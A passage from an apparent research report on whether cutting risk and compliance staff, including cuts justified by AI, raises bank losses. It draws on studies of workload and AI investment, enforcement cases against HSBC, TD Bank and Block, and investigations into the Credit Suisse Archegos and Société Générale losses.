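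Their other test used state laws requiring paid sick leave. After a state passed such a law, losses fell at banks based there compared with banks elsewhere. Only three of the 26 banks were in these states, and one of the three was in Rhode Island, which passed its law in 2017, the last year of the data. When the researchers counted from the date the laws took effect instead of the date they passed, the estimate became weaker, and in the strictest version it was no longer statistically significant. A sick-leave law might well reduce mistakes, since fewer people come to work ill, but it does not require banks to train anyone, and training was supposed to be the main reason for the lower losses.

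The study makes it plausible that the way a bank treats its staff affects its losses. It provides weaker evidence that training causes the effect, and little evidence about layoffs, because a bank could dismiss half its compliance analysts, keep all its written policies and get the same score. Curti and colleagues included total headcount only to account for size. Banks with more employees recorded more losses, as one would expect of larger businesses, but headcount had no clear link with losses per dollar of assets. Because that total combines tellers and traders with control staff, it cannot show whether a bank can safely do without some of its risk managers.

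### When fewer staff make fewer errors

Workload per employee is closer to what a layoff changes. Xu, Tan and Netessine (2020), in *The Impact of Workload on Operational Risk*, studied 1,441 operational risk events over 16 months at a commercial bank in China. The error rate fell at first as workload rose, then began to climb. Employees with too little to do tended to take risks in pursuit of better results, while those with too much juggled tasks and did lower-quality work.

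A department on the left side of the U, where people are underemployed, could therefore make fewer errors after losing some staff. Block would be an example if it was still overstaffed in 2026, which Jack Dorsey denies. If a department is already on the right side, the same cut makes its work worse. A bank that tells every department to shrink by 10% will probably improve the work of some and worsen that of others.

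Sometimes it is easy to tell whether a department has slack. The union reported overtime at Commonwealth Bank of Australia's call centres, which suggests they had little. A growing backlog would be similar evidence in a compliance department. Managers who cannot point to idle time or falling volumes before a cut have little reason to think their department has slack.

AI changes the work as well as the number of workers. If software handles half the alerts and the bank dismisses half its analysts, each remaining analyst has as many alerts as before. But the software will probably clear the easy ones, and 40 difficult alerts a day are more work than 40 mixed ones. A bank that measures workload only by the number of cases would miss this increase.

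Xu and colleagues also estimated that the bank could cut the number of events by more than 3% if employees could move between business lines in the same branch, or between branches in the same line of business, even just once a quarter. This modest gain comes from using existing staff better, but it depends on having employees who can do more than one job. A layoff that leaves one specialist for each task removes that flexibility, and no one can cover when a specialist is away.

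The study covers only one bank over 16 months. Large banks needed 14 months on average to find and book a loss, so the study may miss slow-moving frauds. Its finding about underemployed staff may also not apply to control staff. A branch employee with sales to make can take a risk to improve the numbers, while someone who reconciles accounts has less to gain from that and may use spare time to look into an odd entry. Some frauds can come to light this way, so spare time in a control department is not necessarily waste.

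### Growth without matching controls

Frame and colleagues found that banks that grow faster have more operational losses. For each standard deviation increase in asset growth, losses per dollar of assets were about 24% higher. The link appeared only among banks that were expanding. Growth through mergers and through ordinary business both raised losses, and most of the increase came from improper business practices and badly designed products.

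They list insufficient staffing as one possible reason, since managers and employees may not be able to keep up with the extra business. They also mention sales incentives that reward risky practices and the difficulty of combining two companies after a merger. They did not test staffing separately. Expanding banks were usually hiring, and the researchers got the same result when they used growth in the number of employees to predict growth in assets. Having more employees did not protect these banks, perhaps because many of the employees were new or in the wrong departments.

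Standard Chartered plans to expand while it cuts risk and compliance roles, and the consequences of growth may take years to appear. Banks that grew faster in 2005 and 2006 had higher operational losses during the financial crisis, by about 87% of the average loss rate for each standard deviation of earlier growth.

Frame and colleagues found no comparable link at banks whose assets were shrinking. That finding offers little reassurance about layoffs, because a bank that cuts staff but keeps the business has as much to check as before, unlike a bank that cuts staff because it sold the business.

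### Losses at banks that invested in AI

*AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025), the study closest to the question, examined 36 large US banking groups from 2010 to 2018. It measured investment in AI by the share of each bank's employees with AI skills, which other researchers had estimated from a large collection of online CVs. A share one standard deviation higher was associated with 24% higher operational losses, or about $12 million more a quarter for the median bank. *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?* (2025), a shorter account by the same economists, reports 4% higher losses for every 10% increase in AI investment.

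The extra losses came from external fraud, problems with clients and products, and system failures. McLemore and Mihov suggest that AI tools give criminals new ways into a bank's systems, that models trained on past lending can discriminate against some customers, and that new software may not work well with old platforms. They also point out that when fewer people oversee an automated process, a bank may take longer to notice problems. They found no link with processing errors or internal fraud. If AI prevented clerical mistakes at these banks, it did not prevent enough of them to reduce losses.

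Banks that already had many losses might have hired AI specialists to fix the problem, which would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, McLemore and Mihov used the universities from which each bank had traditionally recruited. Banks with ties to universities that were strong in AI research before 2010, when few companies cared about it, later found it easier to hire AI specialists. The extra AI hiring predicted by these ties was also associated with higher losses. The ties are a better instrument than a state's gender equality index because they have a clear connection to AI hiring. But banks that recruited scientists and engineers from leading universities may also have run more complicated businesses, which tend to lose more.

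The study has two drawbacks for judging the cuts of 2026. Its data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. AI in banks at that time mostly meant statistical models that scored transactions or loans, and today's systems can do far more of a control analyst's job. The study also measures banks' hiring of AI specialists to build new systems, not whether the banks dismissed anyone as a result.

Another of its findings may carry over better. The link between AI and losses was stronger at banks with weaker risk management and internal controls. A bank that introduces AI and cuts its control staff at the same time could join that group. McLemore and Mihov suggest that banks may need good risk management to use AI safely. If they are right, a bank would do better to keep its control staff until it has learned how the new system fails.

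### What is known about risk departments

Several other studies tie losses to the quality of a bank's controls. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, Chernobai and colleagues traced most publicly reported losses at US financial firms to a breakdown of internal controls. Anand and colleagues report that Abdymomunov and Mihov (2019) found lower operational losses during and after the financial crisis at firms that had managed risk better before it. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) examined how risk controls relate to the danger of extreme losses at US bank holding companies. These studies support the idea that controls prevent losses, but they are less useful for deciding how many people a bank needs to run them, because a small expert department may be better than a large, careless one.

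In work presented at an economics conference, McLemore, Frame and colleagues found that US banks recovered a smaller share of their operational losses during economic downturns. Such recoveries can come from insurers, for example, or from people the bank paid by mistake. The researchers concluded that limited resources in risk management departments were a plausible explanation. If so, understaffing may make losses more expensive even when it does not make them more frequent, because staff have less time to recover the money. But people who owe the money are also less able to repay it in a downturn, so the staffing explanation is far from certain.

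None of these researchers compared a bank's losses before and after it cut control staff. The Federal Reserve is well placed to make that comparison because it already knows which bank suffered each loss and when. It would also need quarterly figures on staffing and workload in each bank's operations, risk, compliance and audit departments. It could then compare banks that cut control staff with similar banks that did not, starting with the small processing errors and external frauds that surface within a year.

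## Enforcement cases in which compliance staff or budgets were held down

Enforcement orders sometimes include how many people were running a control when it failed, which loss records leave out. When US authorities settle a money-laundering case with a bank, they publish an account of what went wrong, drawn partly from the bank's emails, budgets and staffing plans. In a criminal case, the bank has to admit that the account is true. Two of the largest settlements, with HSBC Bank USA in 2012 and TD Bank in 2024, cover several years in which executives deliberately kept a compliance department small.

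HSBC stopped replacing people who left, and TD kept its budget from growing. Neither bank dismissed its analysts in one large layoff. At the payments company Block, the number of customers grew faster than the staff who reviewed their transactions.

### HSBC Bank USA: a staffing freeze

From 2003 to 2006, HSBC Bank USA, the American arm of the London-based group, operated under a written agreement with its regulators that required it to strengthen its anti-money-laundering (AML) controls by knowing its customers better and watching wire transfers more closely. By 2007, a year after the regulators lifted the agreement, the bank had fewer AML employees than its own plans called for, according to the facts it admitted to the Department of Justice. That year, senior business executives told the AML department to "freeze" its staffing as part of a bank-wide drive to cut costs and raise return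 on equity.

The department did this by leaving posts empty when people left, combining several jobs into one and creating no new positions. When the bank's AML director left in 2007, the head of compliance took over the work as well as her own job. Soon afterwards the top compliance officer for North America also left, and executives asked the general counsel to add that role to her own. The group's head of compliance objected. Two senior executives later confirmed that the roles were merged mainly to save money.

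In March 2008 a compliance executive reviewed the AML programme and found four employees handling the 13,000 to 15,000 alerts that wire transfers produced each month. Each person had about 3,500 alerts a month, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour day without breaks. By the time of the settlement, about 430 people were doing the same work.

Senior executives saw the review, but the bank did not begin to fix the shortage until late 2009. Meanwhile, AML employees noticed that managers discouraged requests for more staff, and the employees stopped asking. A board that looked only at the number of posts requested would have thought the shortage was easing.

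According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2012) from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), thousands of the bank's alerts piled up unreviewed, and staff often closed others without examining them adequately. The bank's software mostly ignored wire transfers from countries with a low risk rating. In 2008 the bank lowered one country's rating and then cleared more than 4,000 waiting alerts at once.

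In 2010 and 2011, under an order from the OCC, the bank went back over thousands of alerts that it had left in the backlog or closed after a poor review, and sampled other transactions. It then filed hundreds of overdue reports on transactions worth several billion dollars. These reports are some of the best evidence in the case that the skipped work mattered.

#### How much was the freeze to blame?

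At least $881 million in drug money passed through the bank, but the freeze cannot explain all of it, because much of the money never produced an alert for anyone to review. Since 2002, the bank had given Mexico its lowest risk rating, so between 2006 and May 2009 its software skipped more than $670 billion in wire transfers from its sister bank, HSBC Mexico.

The bank also bought physical dollars in bulk from other banks. One or at times two compliance officers checked the business's roughly 500 to 600 customers by hand. In July 2006, less than three months after FinCEN had warned banks about drug cash smuggled into Mexico, the business stopped its regular monthly checks on other HSBC companies. From then until the end of 2008, it bought more than $9.4 billion in cash from HSBC Mexico.

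Both decisions came before the freeze, which probably kept the bank from correcting them. An AML department with more time might have asked why Mexico counted as a standard risk, but four people with three minutes per alert would not have. HSBC executives in London made this worse by not warning their American colleagues about the problems they knew of in Mexico.

#### The bill

In December 2012, the Department of Justice announced that HSBC would forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties. HSBC also accepted a five-year agreement under which prosecutors could revive the charges. The bank's payment to the OCC also covered FinCEN's $500 million penalty, so that penalty did not add to the total. The forfeiture also settled separate violations of US sanctions, so the full $1.9 billion cannot be attributed to understaffing.

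The civil penalties concerned only the AML programme, and they were far larger than anything the bank could have saved. In 2011 the bank spent $244 million on AML, about nine times as much as in 2009, so the 2009 budget was roughly $27 million. The penalties were about 25 times the 2009 budget. Between January 2010 and May 2012 the bank also went from 92 full-time AML employees and 25 consultants to about 880 employees and 267 consultants.

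### TD Bank: a flat budget

TD Bank, the American subsidiary of a large Canadian group, had also been penalised before. In 2013 it paid $37.5 million for failing to report a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme in time, and FinCEN's director criticised its "poorly resourced and trained staff". Over the next decade the bank grew quickly, but its AML budget did not.

The group expected every department's budget to stay level from year to year, a rule that executives called the "flat cost paradigm". The two executives who ran the AML programme listed keeping to it among their achievements in their annual self-assessments. In its plea agreement with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that it had spent less on its US AML programme in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose about 26%. In 2019 the chief AML officer had emailed the executive responsible for the budget about the bank's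 "historical underspend" on compliance, but the budget still barely changed.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives more detail on staffing. TD accepted the order but admitted only the facts that were also in its plea. The rest is FinCEN's account, though much of it relies on the bank's internal documents. In 2016 the head of the unit that investigated alerts reported that it was more than a dozen people short, but recommended waiting to hire. By 2018 the bank had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts and was reviewing fewer than 60% on time. When a senior executive expressed concern in 2019, the chief AML officer's answer included looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

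Extra full-time staff, overtime and contractors finally cleared the backlog in 2020. By 2022 the department had fewer people than in 2020, though alerts were still increasing. The bank nearly doubled its AML staff in the six months to May 2024, when the investigations were well under way.

#### Shortages that moved along the chain

Clearing the alerts created a new backlog of account closures. Investigators found more customers whose accounts the bank should close, but for a long time a single employee handled thousands of closure requests a year. Between 2018 and 2021, closing an account took nearly four months on average, and customers the bank had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion through their accounts.

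Another staff shortage at TD discouraged branch employees from reporting suspicious customers. Da Ying Sze moved about $474 million through the bank between January 2018 and February 2021, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day. He gave branch employees gift cards, but some still reported him on an internal form for unusual transactions. The understaffed team that read these forms found the repeated reports a burden, and in August 2020 a manager allowed it to tell branches that they need not send more about customers like Sze unless the activity changed or went on beyond 60 days. Several branch employees took this to mean that the bank had accepted the risk.

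#### What the software did not check

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank's automated monitoring left out 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. It skipped nearly all domestic electronic transfers, such as payroll deposits and bill payments, as well as most cheques and transfers between TD accounts. Many of these payments were harmless. In 2012, employees had proposed a rule to cover domestic transfers, but an executive rejected it.

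The bank added no monitoring rules between 2014 and late 2022, and removed at least nine. In 2011 it had switched off a rule that flagged large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust its settings, and left it off until late 2022. A supposed jewellery business later deposited over $122 million in cash in one account without triggering any alerts. The disabled rule would have produced about 161 alerts on that account, and another 271 on accounts that Sze's network controlled.

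TD added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two monitoring rules written for wire transfers. The rules flagged $10,000 of deposits or $9,000 of transfers within five days. Because the bank limited personal customers to $10,000 of Zelle payments in 30 days, the rules could almost never flag a personal customer's Zelle activity. TD nevertheless told the OCC that it was monitoring Zelle.

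TD had effectively stopped threshold testing by the start of 2018, and from then until 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 rules because of competing priorities and limited resources. In February 2018, another US bank settled with the Justice Department partly because it had stopped such tests. A senior TD executive discussed the case with an internal committee and assured it that TD, by contrast, did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold.

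The other bank was evidently US Bank, which had capped its alerts. *Board-level Accountability and the New Era of AML Enforcement*, a guide for directors from the law firm Bradley, recounts that FinCEN personally fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000 in 2020. Subordinates and regulators had warned him that the cap was dangerous. US Bank had in effect limited its alerts to what its staff could handle, which hides a staff shortage better than a backlog does, because a backlog appears in the weekly figures.

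#### Penalties

Criminal networks laundered at least $671 million through TD, which had refused to let its compliance budget grow. The bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four US agencies, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). FinCEN announced that TD must also accept a four-year monitor and review past transactions for reports it should have filed. The OCC capped the assets of TD's US business, which prevents that business from growing, and can lower the cap if the bank falls behind on its compliance fixes. Financial Services Perspectives (2024), a legal blog, suggested that the cap might hurt the bank more than the fines.

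### Staff or software?

TD's software was at least as much to blame as its thin staffing, and each problem made the other worse. The bank began upgrading its monitoring system in late 2016 and expected to finish by October 2017, but it didn't finish until December 2019. By then it was considering a replacement, which it chose in early 2021 and began to install in August 2024. During both projects it paused most changes to its monitoring rules. Employees who pointed out gaps were told that the new system would address them.

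Poor software also used up staff time. According to FinCEN, a 2019 budget discussion at TD indicated that the bank was spending more on staff to keep its backlog from growing, and that technical failures had caused part of the backlog. One consultant had found that outdated settings were producing many alerts that kept analysts from focusing on riskier customers.

A defender of AI-justified cuts can fairly say that these banks failed because they did too much by hand and with old tools. An AI system that read every alert would have been a great improvement on four people at HSBC with three minutes per alert, or on TD's backlog of 70,000 alerts. Software that checked the 92% of transactions TD ignored might have caught even more.

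But the budget rule that held down TD's staff also limited spending on its software. Managers postponed monitoring projects to save money and described new rules as "regrettable spend" unless something forced the bank to write them. A bank that adopts AI mainly to cut costs may also put off maintaining it. An AI that reviewed alerts would also have done nothing about the rules TD had switched off, because those rules produced no alerts. And for 98% of domestic electronic transfers, the monitoring system lacked the transaction codes it needed. At TD, it was usually employees who noticed such gaps.

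Better monitoring can also increase the need for staff. When TD tested its new system in 2023, the system found so many more transactions to examine that the bank estimated it would need almost three times as many AML employees. An AI that only finds suspicious transactions would add to this need, so a bank could avoid hiring only if AI could also do most of the review reliably.

The Sze case complicates the arguments on both sides. Software with the right rules would have flagged his accounts hundreds of times. A report on large purchases of bank cheques repeatedly singled out companies in his network, but its only recipient, the executive in charge of US AML compliance, did not read it carefully. Tellers knew about the laundering without any software. A back-office employee answered "oh it 100% is" when a branch colleague asked how Sze's cheque purchases could not be money laundering.

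### Block: a business that outgrew its staff

Block's Cash App grew faster than its compliance staff could handle, though the company does not appear to have cut or frozen that staff. In its *Consent Order* (2025), New York's financial regulator, NYDFS, found that Block's unreviewed alerts rose from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. The regulator said this happened because Block had failed to predict how many alerts and staff its new customers would require, and because its new monitoring tools produced more alerts. The regulator did not publish staff numbers, so it is impossible to work out how many alerts each analyst faced.

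Block was late in filing reports it owed the authorities. Its own procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to recommend whether to file one. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 129 days to file, and sometimes more than a year. It took an average of 70 days just to open an investigation.

The order also describes weaknesses that more analysts alone would not have fixed. Customers could open many limited accounts, even using details they shared with someone Block had banned. About 25 to 30 people in a Russian criminal network opened 8,359 accounts before Block found them in an internal investigation in 2022. For Bitcoin payments, Block's system raised an alert only if the recipient's wallet had more than 1% exposure to terrorism-linked wallets, and blocked the payment automatically only above 10%. The legal limit is zero, and Block had no risk analysis to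 justify its settings.

Block paid $40 million without admitting the findings (Claims Journal, 2025). Three months earlier, it had agreed to pay 48 state regulators $80 million over similar failings, according to the Conference of State Bank Supervisors' announcement, *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*.

This is the closest precedent for Standard Chartered's plan to grow with fewer control staff. Halving the number of analysts raises each one's workload as much as doubling the number of customers. Growth is easier to excuse, because a company can underestimate it, but it knows in advance how many people a planned cut will leave.

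New York credited Block with hiring more compliance staff and working through its backlogs. It also required an independent monitor for 12 months from April 2025, partly to check that Block's repairs would prevent another backlog. Block announced its 4,000 job cuts on 26 February 2026, about six weeks before the monitor's term ended, so the monitor was well placed to see whether the cuts reached the compliance department. However, the monitor's findings go to the regulator, not the public. Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* (2025) quoted a former Justice Department lawyer who called the monitor's appointment significant because of the expense it can bring.

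In July 2026 Block settled again, for $45 million, with 46 state attorneys general who alleged that it had misled Cash App users about safety and done too little to stop fraud. According to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $45 Million from Block for Enabling Fraud* (2026), Cash App had no real phone line until 2021, so locked-out customers searched the web for one and often reached scammers posing as customer service.

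The conduct came before the 2026 cuts, so the case is not evidence of their effects. But the remedy limits how far Block can replace customer service staff with software in the future, because the company must have a person available by phone for at least 13.5 hours a day and by live chat for at least 18.

### Citigroup: cutting jobs while repairing controls

Citigroup is the closest case to a counterexample. In October 2020 the OCC fined it $400 million, and both the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered it to repair its risk management, data and internal controls. Citigroup announced 20,000 job cuts in January 2024, while those orders were still in force. If staff cuts always severely damaged controls, it should have had great difficulty satisfying its regulators.

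In July 2024 the Federal Reserve and the OCC fined Citigroup another $136 million for making too little progress on repairs to its controls, especially on the quality of its data. The OCC also began requiring the bank to show that it was giving the repairs enough resources. The job cuts were only six months old, so most of the delay must have come before them. In December 2025, with the cuts well advanced, the OCC withdrew that requirement.

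That decision suggests that a large bank can shrink and still persuade a supervisor that its repairs are on course, but it does not establish that the cuts were harmless. Citigroup was removing layers of management company-wide while spending heavily on the repairs, and for a time the OCC was checking that it did. HSBC and TD, by contrast, held down resources in the AML department itself. Whether somebody protects the people who run a bank's controls probably matters more than the size of its total cuts.

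### Selection bias in enforcement records

Enforcement orders exist only where something went badly wrong. If 40 banks froze compliance hiring and four were later punished, the orders would cover those four and omit the other 36. Researchers therefore cannot use the orders to estimate how likely a freeze is to lead to a failure, or how much a freeze raises that likelihood. Estimating either would require the same staffing figures from banks that were never punished.

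Regulators are also looking for causes after the fact. Almost any large department has a memo asking for more staff, and that memo looks like an accurate warning once investigators find drug money. HSBC and TD both had other faults, including bad risk ratings, weak audits, poor training and executives who did not pass on bad news, so no one can separate the effect of staffing from the rest.

Still, HSBC's review of March 2008 and TD's internal warnings of 2016 and 2018 identified the staff shortages years before any penalty, so the evidence of understaffing does not depend on hindsight. TD's alert backlog lasted while the unit was short of people and cleared when more arrived. This is good evidence that the shortage delayed the work, though it does not prove that the shortage let criminals in.

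The record is also incomplete in the other direction, because a bank that reviews too little may never be caught. TD filed no suspicious activity report on the supposed jewellery business until the police contacted it, 13 months after the accounts opened. Similar failures may have gone unpunished where the police did not investigate.

Attempts to fix understaffing can also go wrong. Consent orders often make a bank review its staffing, but in American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles*, Scott Rosenbaum of the advisory firm Stout and a colleague said that such reviews sometimes look at the size of a bank's assets and ignore its alerts and future products. Hurried hiring also causes problems. FinCEN quoted TD employees who called the contractors' work on the backlog "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent" and said it created more confusion for permanent staff. A firm that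 dismisses experienced analysts and then finds that its AI falls short may not be able to replace their skills quickly.

Public enforcement took years. HSBC's freeze began in 2007, the public orders came in October 2010 and the penalties in December 2012. Block's backlog had passed 169,000 alerts by 2020, and New York's order came in 2025. At that pace, the first public orders over cuts made in 2026 would appear around 2030. Supervisors usually know sooner. The OCC, for example, sent HSBC Bank USA's board 83 formal notices about AML problems between 2005 and 2009.

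These firms left too few people to handle the same or a growing amount of work, and their software followed fixed rules. None of them replaced its staff with today's kind of AI, so the cases apply most directly to a firm that says AI has taken over the work when it has not, or that cuts staff before the AI is ready. Where AI does review alerts as well as the people who left, the narrower lesson from TD is that somebody still has to decide what the system looks at, test its cut-offs and have the money to change them.

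## Investigations of large losses where risk teams had thinned out

Regulators can count unread alerts, but it is harder for them to tell from outside whether a risk manager gave in too easily to a trader. After a very large loss, a bank's board sometimes pays for an investigation, and the investigators can find this out by reading what staff wrote to each other before the loss. Investigations at Credit Suisse in 2021 and Société Générale in 2008 both found that experienced people had left the teams that should have limited the losses. Both also found other causes, some of which probably mattered more.

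### How Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion

In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos Capital Management, a New York firm that invested former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang's fortune, could not pay what it owed. The board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss, which interviewed more than 80 people over three months and published its findings as Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

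Archegos mostly bet on share prices through contracts called swaps. In a simple case, a client betting on $25,000 of shares gives the bank a $5,000 deposit, called initial margin. If the shares rise to $28,000, the bank pays the client $3,000, and if they fall to $22,000, the client pays the bank $3,000. The bank usually buys the shares itself, so price changes cancel out and it earns interest and fees. It is in danger only if the client stops paying while the shares are falling, because then it has only the deposit to cover its losses until it can sell the shares.

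In 2019 Credit Suisse cut Archegos's standard deposit on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. At the time the swaps were mostly bets that shares would fall, which offset shares that Archegos held through the bank. In 2020 Archegos switched to betting on rises, and the bank kept the low rate. The deposits were also fixed in dollars, so they covered less of each position as prices rose. By September 2020 they averaged 5.9%. The bets were concentrated in a few companies, such as ViacomCBS, and the bank would need days or weeks to sell so many shares without driving down the price.

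Several of these shares fell sharply in the week of 22 March 2021. Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion, and Archegos replied that it had run out of cash. The bank had earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020 and lost more than 300 times that amount.

### Limits that nobody enforced

Two teams had the job of preventing this. Prime Services Risk, a first-line unit inside the business that served hedge funds, set clients' deposits and had to keep clients within their limits. The credit risk department, in the second line, set those limits. Its own system did not show Archegos's individual positions, so it had to ask Prime Services Risk for them.

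The bank set a $20 million limit on what it might lose if Archegos defaulted in fairly bad conditions, but in August 2020 it estimated that loss at $528 million. It also set a $250 million limit on the loss in a simulated stock market crash, and in July 2020 the simulated loss reached $828 million. Archegos exceeded the crash limit almost every week from mid-July until it defaulted.

The bank responded largely by loosening the limits. When the credit risk department objected in late August, the head of Prime Services Risk asked it to test Archegos against a milder crash, in which shares in developed markets fell 20% instead of 30%. The department agreed, but Archegos was still at nearly twice its limit. In October and November a senior risk officer approved temporary exceptions to a separate limit at the British subsidiary that held the swaps. In December the bank moved the swaps to another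 subsidiary with a higher limit, which Archegos immediately exceeded. Early in 2021 the credit risk department downgraded Archegos's credit rating and, in the same review, raised the $20 million limit to $50 million and the $250 million limit to $500 million.

After the hedge fund Malachite collapsed in March 2020 and cost Credit Suisse $214 million, the bank set up a committee of senior managers for clients like Archegos. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020, but set no deadline for reducing the risk and did not discuss the client again for more than five months. By the committee's meeting on 8 March 2021, Archegos had $20 billion of swap positions, four times as much as the next largest client.

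The committee decided that the bank should ask Archegos for another $250 million if it did not soon agree to deposits that rose with its positions. Two weeks earlier, Prime Services Risk had sent Archegos a proposal that would have required about $1.3 billion. The rules that already applied to Archegos's ordinary share account would have required $3 billion.

Archegos ignored the proposal, and the bank never collected the $250 million. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank returned $2.4 billion of Archegos's surplus cash, and both risk teams approved each payment. The contract required the bank to return this money but also let it demand a larger deposit on three days' notice. Managers considered this a "nuclear" option and did not use it.

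### Who had left

Credit Suisse had been cutting costs throughout its investment bank for years while trying to increase revenue. The investigators counted the departures:

| Group | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Managing directors in risk management, whole bank | 2019 to March 2021 | 37 of 94 left |
| Business serving hedge funds, Americas | 2015 to 2020 | Staff down 44%, managing directors down 54% |
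| Same business, Europe, Middle East and Africa | 2015 to 2020 | Staff down 39%, managing directors down 23% |
| Swap traders on the US desk that dealt with Archegos | 2019 | From six to three |
| Prime Services Risk, US | January 2017 to January 2021 | From nine people to eight |

The last row shows that a stable headcount can hide a loss of seniority. Prime Services Risk lost only one post in four years, but it went from two managing directors to one and from three vice presidents to one, and it gained two associates, a junior rank. It still had four directors, but most of the people with senior titles had less experience than the unit was used to. One witness called this "juniorization". Something similar happened across the bank's risk management, where most of the departing managing directors did not leave by choice and about 80% of the new ones were internal promotions.

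The remaining staff had heavy workloads. The Prime Services Risk analyst responsible for Archegos had about 100 clients. Senior members of the US credit risk team for hedge funds said they were often "playing catch up" on annual client reviews and investigations of limit breaches. In October 2020 the bank's internal auditors found 1,004 open limit breaches in its trading business. Those caused by market movements had been open for 100 days on average. The auditors blamed a lack of deadlines and overreliance on individual judgement. Paul, Weiss thought understaffing also appeared to be a significant factor.

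In February 2020 the head of Prime Services Risk died in an accident. The bank gave the post to a sales executive who had managed the Archegos relationship for several years and had never held a risk role. He remained Archegos's main contact at the bank. The vacancy did not result from job cuts, and executives could have hired someone with risk experience. But earlier departures made the choice more dangerous because they left the new head as the only managing director in the US unit, so he had to learn the work from people junior to him.

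The bank was also slow to pay for better software. In September 2020 its technology staff proposed a change, at an estimated cost of $150,000, that would have recalculated deposits on long-term swaps as share prices rose. The change appeared in drafts of the 2021 technology plan but was still unfunded when Archegos defaulted. Emails indicate that the head of Prime Services Risk next asked about it on 16 March 2021, nine days before the default. The change might not have prevented the $5.5 billion loss, since Archegos would still have had to agree to pay more, but it would have given the bank a routine reason to ask.

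### What more staff would not have fixed

Junior staff warned their supervisors of the danger. On 3 September 2020 the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos wrote to his supervisor that Prime Services Risk in New York was not "adequately staffed to be reliable". He said that everyone he would trust to stand up to the sales side had gone, and that "a salesperson learning the role" was running the team. In February 2021 the Prime Services Risk analyst warned his boss that Archegos probably had the same large positions at other banks, and that if they all demanded larger deposits at once, they could force it to sell. The credit risk analyst raised the same point with his own supervisors the next day, but nobody raised it with the committee in March.

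Senior people also had enough information to act. Every week the two co-heads of the business received a report on four to six clients that needed attention, and from November 2019 Archegos was one of them. Each co-head later said that swaps with American clients were not his responsibility. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March 2021, when it said it could not pay.

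The business had a reason to be lenient with Archegos, which it expected to bring in $40 million in revenue in 2021. When the credit risk department wanted another $1 billion in deposits that February, the head of Prime Services Risk replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". He asked Archegos for $750 million, and it agreed to $500 million, most of which it already had at the bank.

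Some of the most damaging decisions also came before the sales executive took over. Both risk teams approved the cut in Archegos's deposits in 2019, after an analysis that was reasonable for the positions it held at the time. The Malachite loss came from a different business, which suggests that the bank tolerated broken limits beyond one weak unit, although the same credit risk analyst covered both clients.

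The bank was also less short of capacity than it seemed. It moved four clients to deposits that adjusted automatically between September 2020 and the default, and 195 in the 90 days after the default. It had brought in extra staff and consultants by then, but the size of the increase suggests that the work had been a low priority before.

Credit Suisse's risk model also weakened its controls. In January 2020 the bank changed the method behind the $20 million limit, and some of the new figures were wrong. Staff got used to either investigating high figures at length or discounting them. In early March 2021, less than three weeks before the default, the model estimated the possible loss at about $220,000. A bank that replaces risk staff with software still needs people who can tell when the software is wrong, and Credit Suisse was losing those people while it changed the model.

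The staff cuts at Credit Suisse probably weakened the risk team's ability to challenge the business more than its ability to detect risks. Analysts with too many clients still noticed the largest risk, but the experienced colleagues who might have made the business listen had gone. The September email is good evidence for this because an analyst wrote it six months before the loss. However, experienced staff did not always push back. Four weeks after that email, the same analyst asked, on his department's behalf, for one of the temporary exceptions and described Archegos as willing to cooperate. His senior colleagues supported the request.

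If this reading is right, an AI system that spotted risky clients sooner would have made little difference, because managers were already ignoring warnings. AI-justified cuts would do similar damage if they removed the people with enough standing to refuse a profitable client, even if the software did all their analysis well.

### Société Générale: controls without curiosity

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had bet €49 billion on stock market indexes without permission. Closing the bets cost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the secret profits he had made in 2007. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspection department, describes how he hid the risk. He entered fictitious trades that seemed to offset his real ones, then cancelled them before anyone asked the other side to confirm them. The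 inspectors counted 947 of these trades, along with seven forged emails that he used to answer questions.

The inspectors said the middle office was "chronically under-staffed" in 2007 after many departures. Trading volumes had doubled in a year, and the front office had grown from 4 to 23 employees in two years. PwC (2008), an accounting firm that the board's special committee hired to assess the failed controls, found that support and control staff had not kept pace with trading. It said the back and middle offices lacked senior people, and that heavy workloads and manual processing had made some controls ineffective. As at Block, the control staff fell behind because the business grew faster than they did, not because of a layoff.

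The most visible effect came from a vacancy. Kerviel's immediate manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody supervised the desk day to day for two and a half months. In March, Kerviel signed off the earnings of his own main account. By the end of that month he had a hidden position of €5.5 billion, which had never exceeded €135 million in the previous two years. The new manager had no trading background and did not check the records of individual trades, which would have exposed the fraud. His own boss knew he was inexperienced but gave him little support.

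#### Alerts that staff closed

The inspectors found 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. One concerned a trade due to mature on a Saturday, and others involved trades with no named counterparty. Control staff usually followed their procedures by asking for an explanation and getting the discrepancy corrected. The procedures did not require them to check whether the explanation was true or to report every large anomaly to a superior. No routine control examined cancelled trades, which were central to the scheme.

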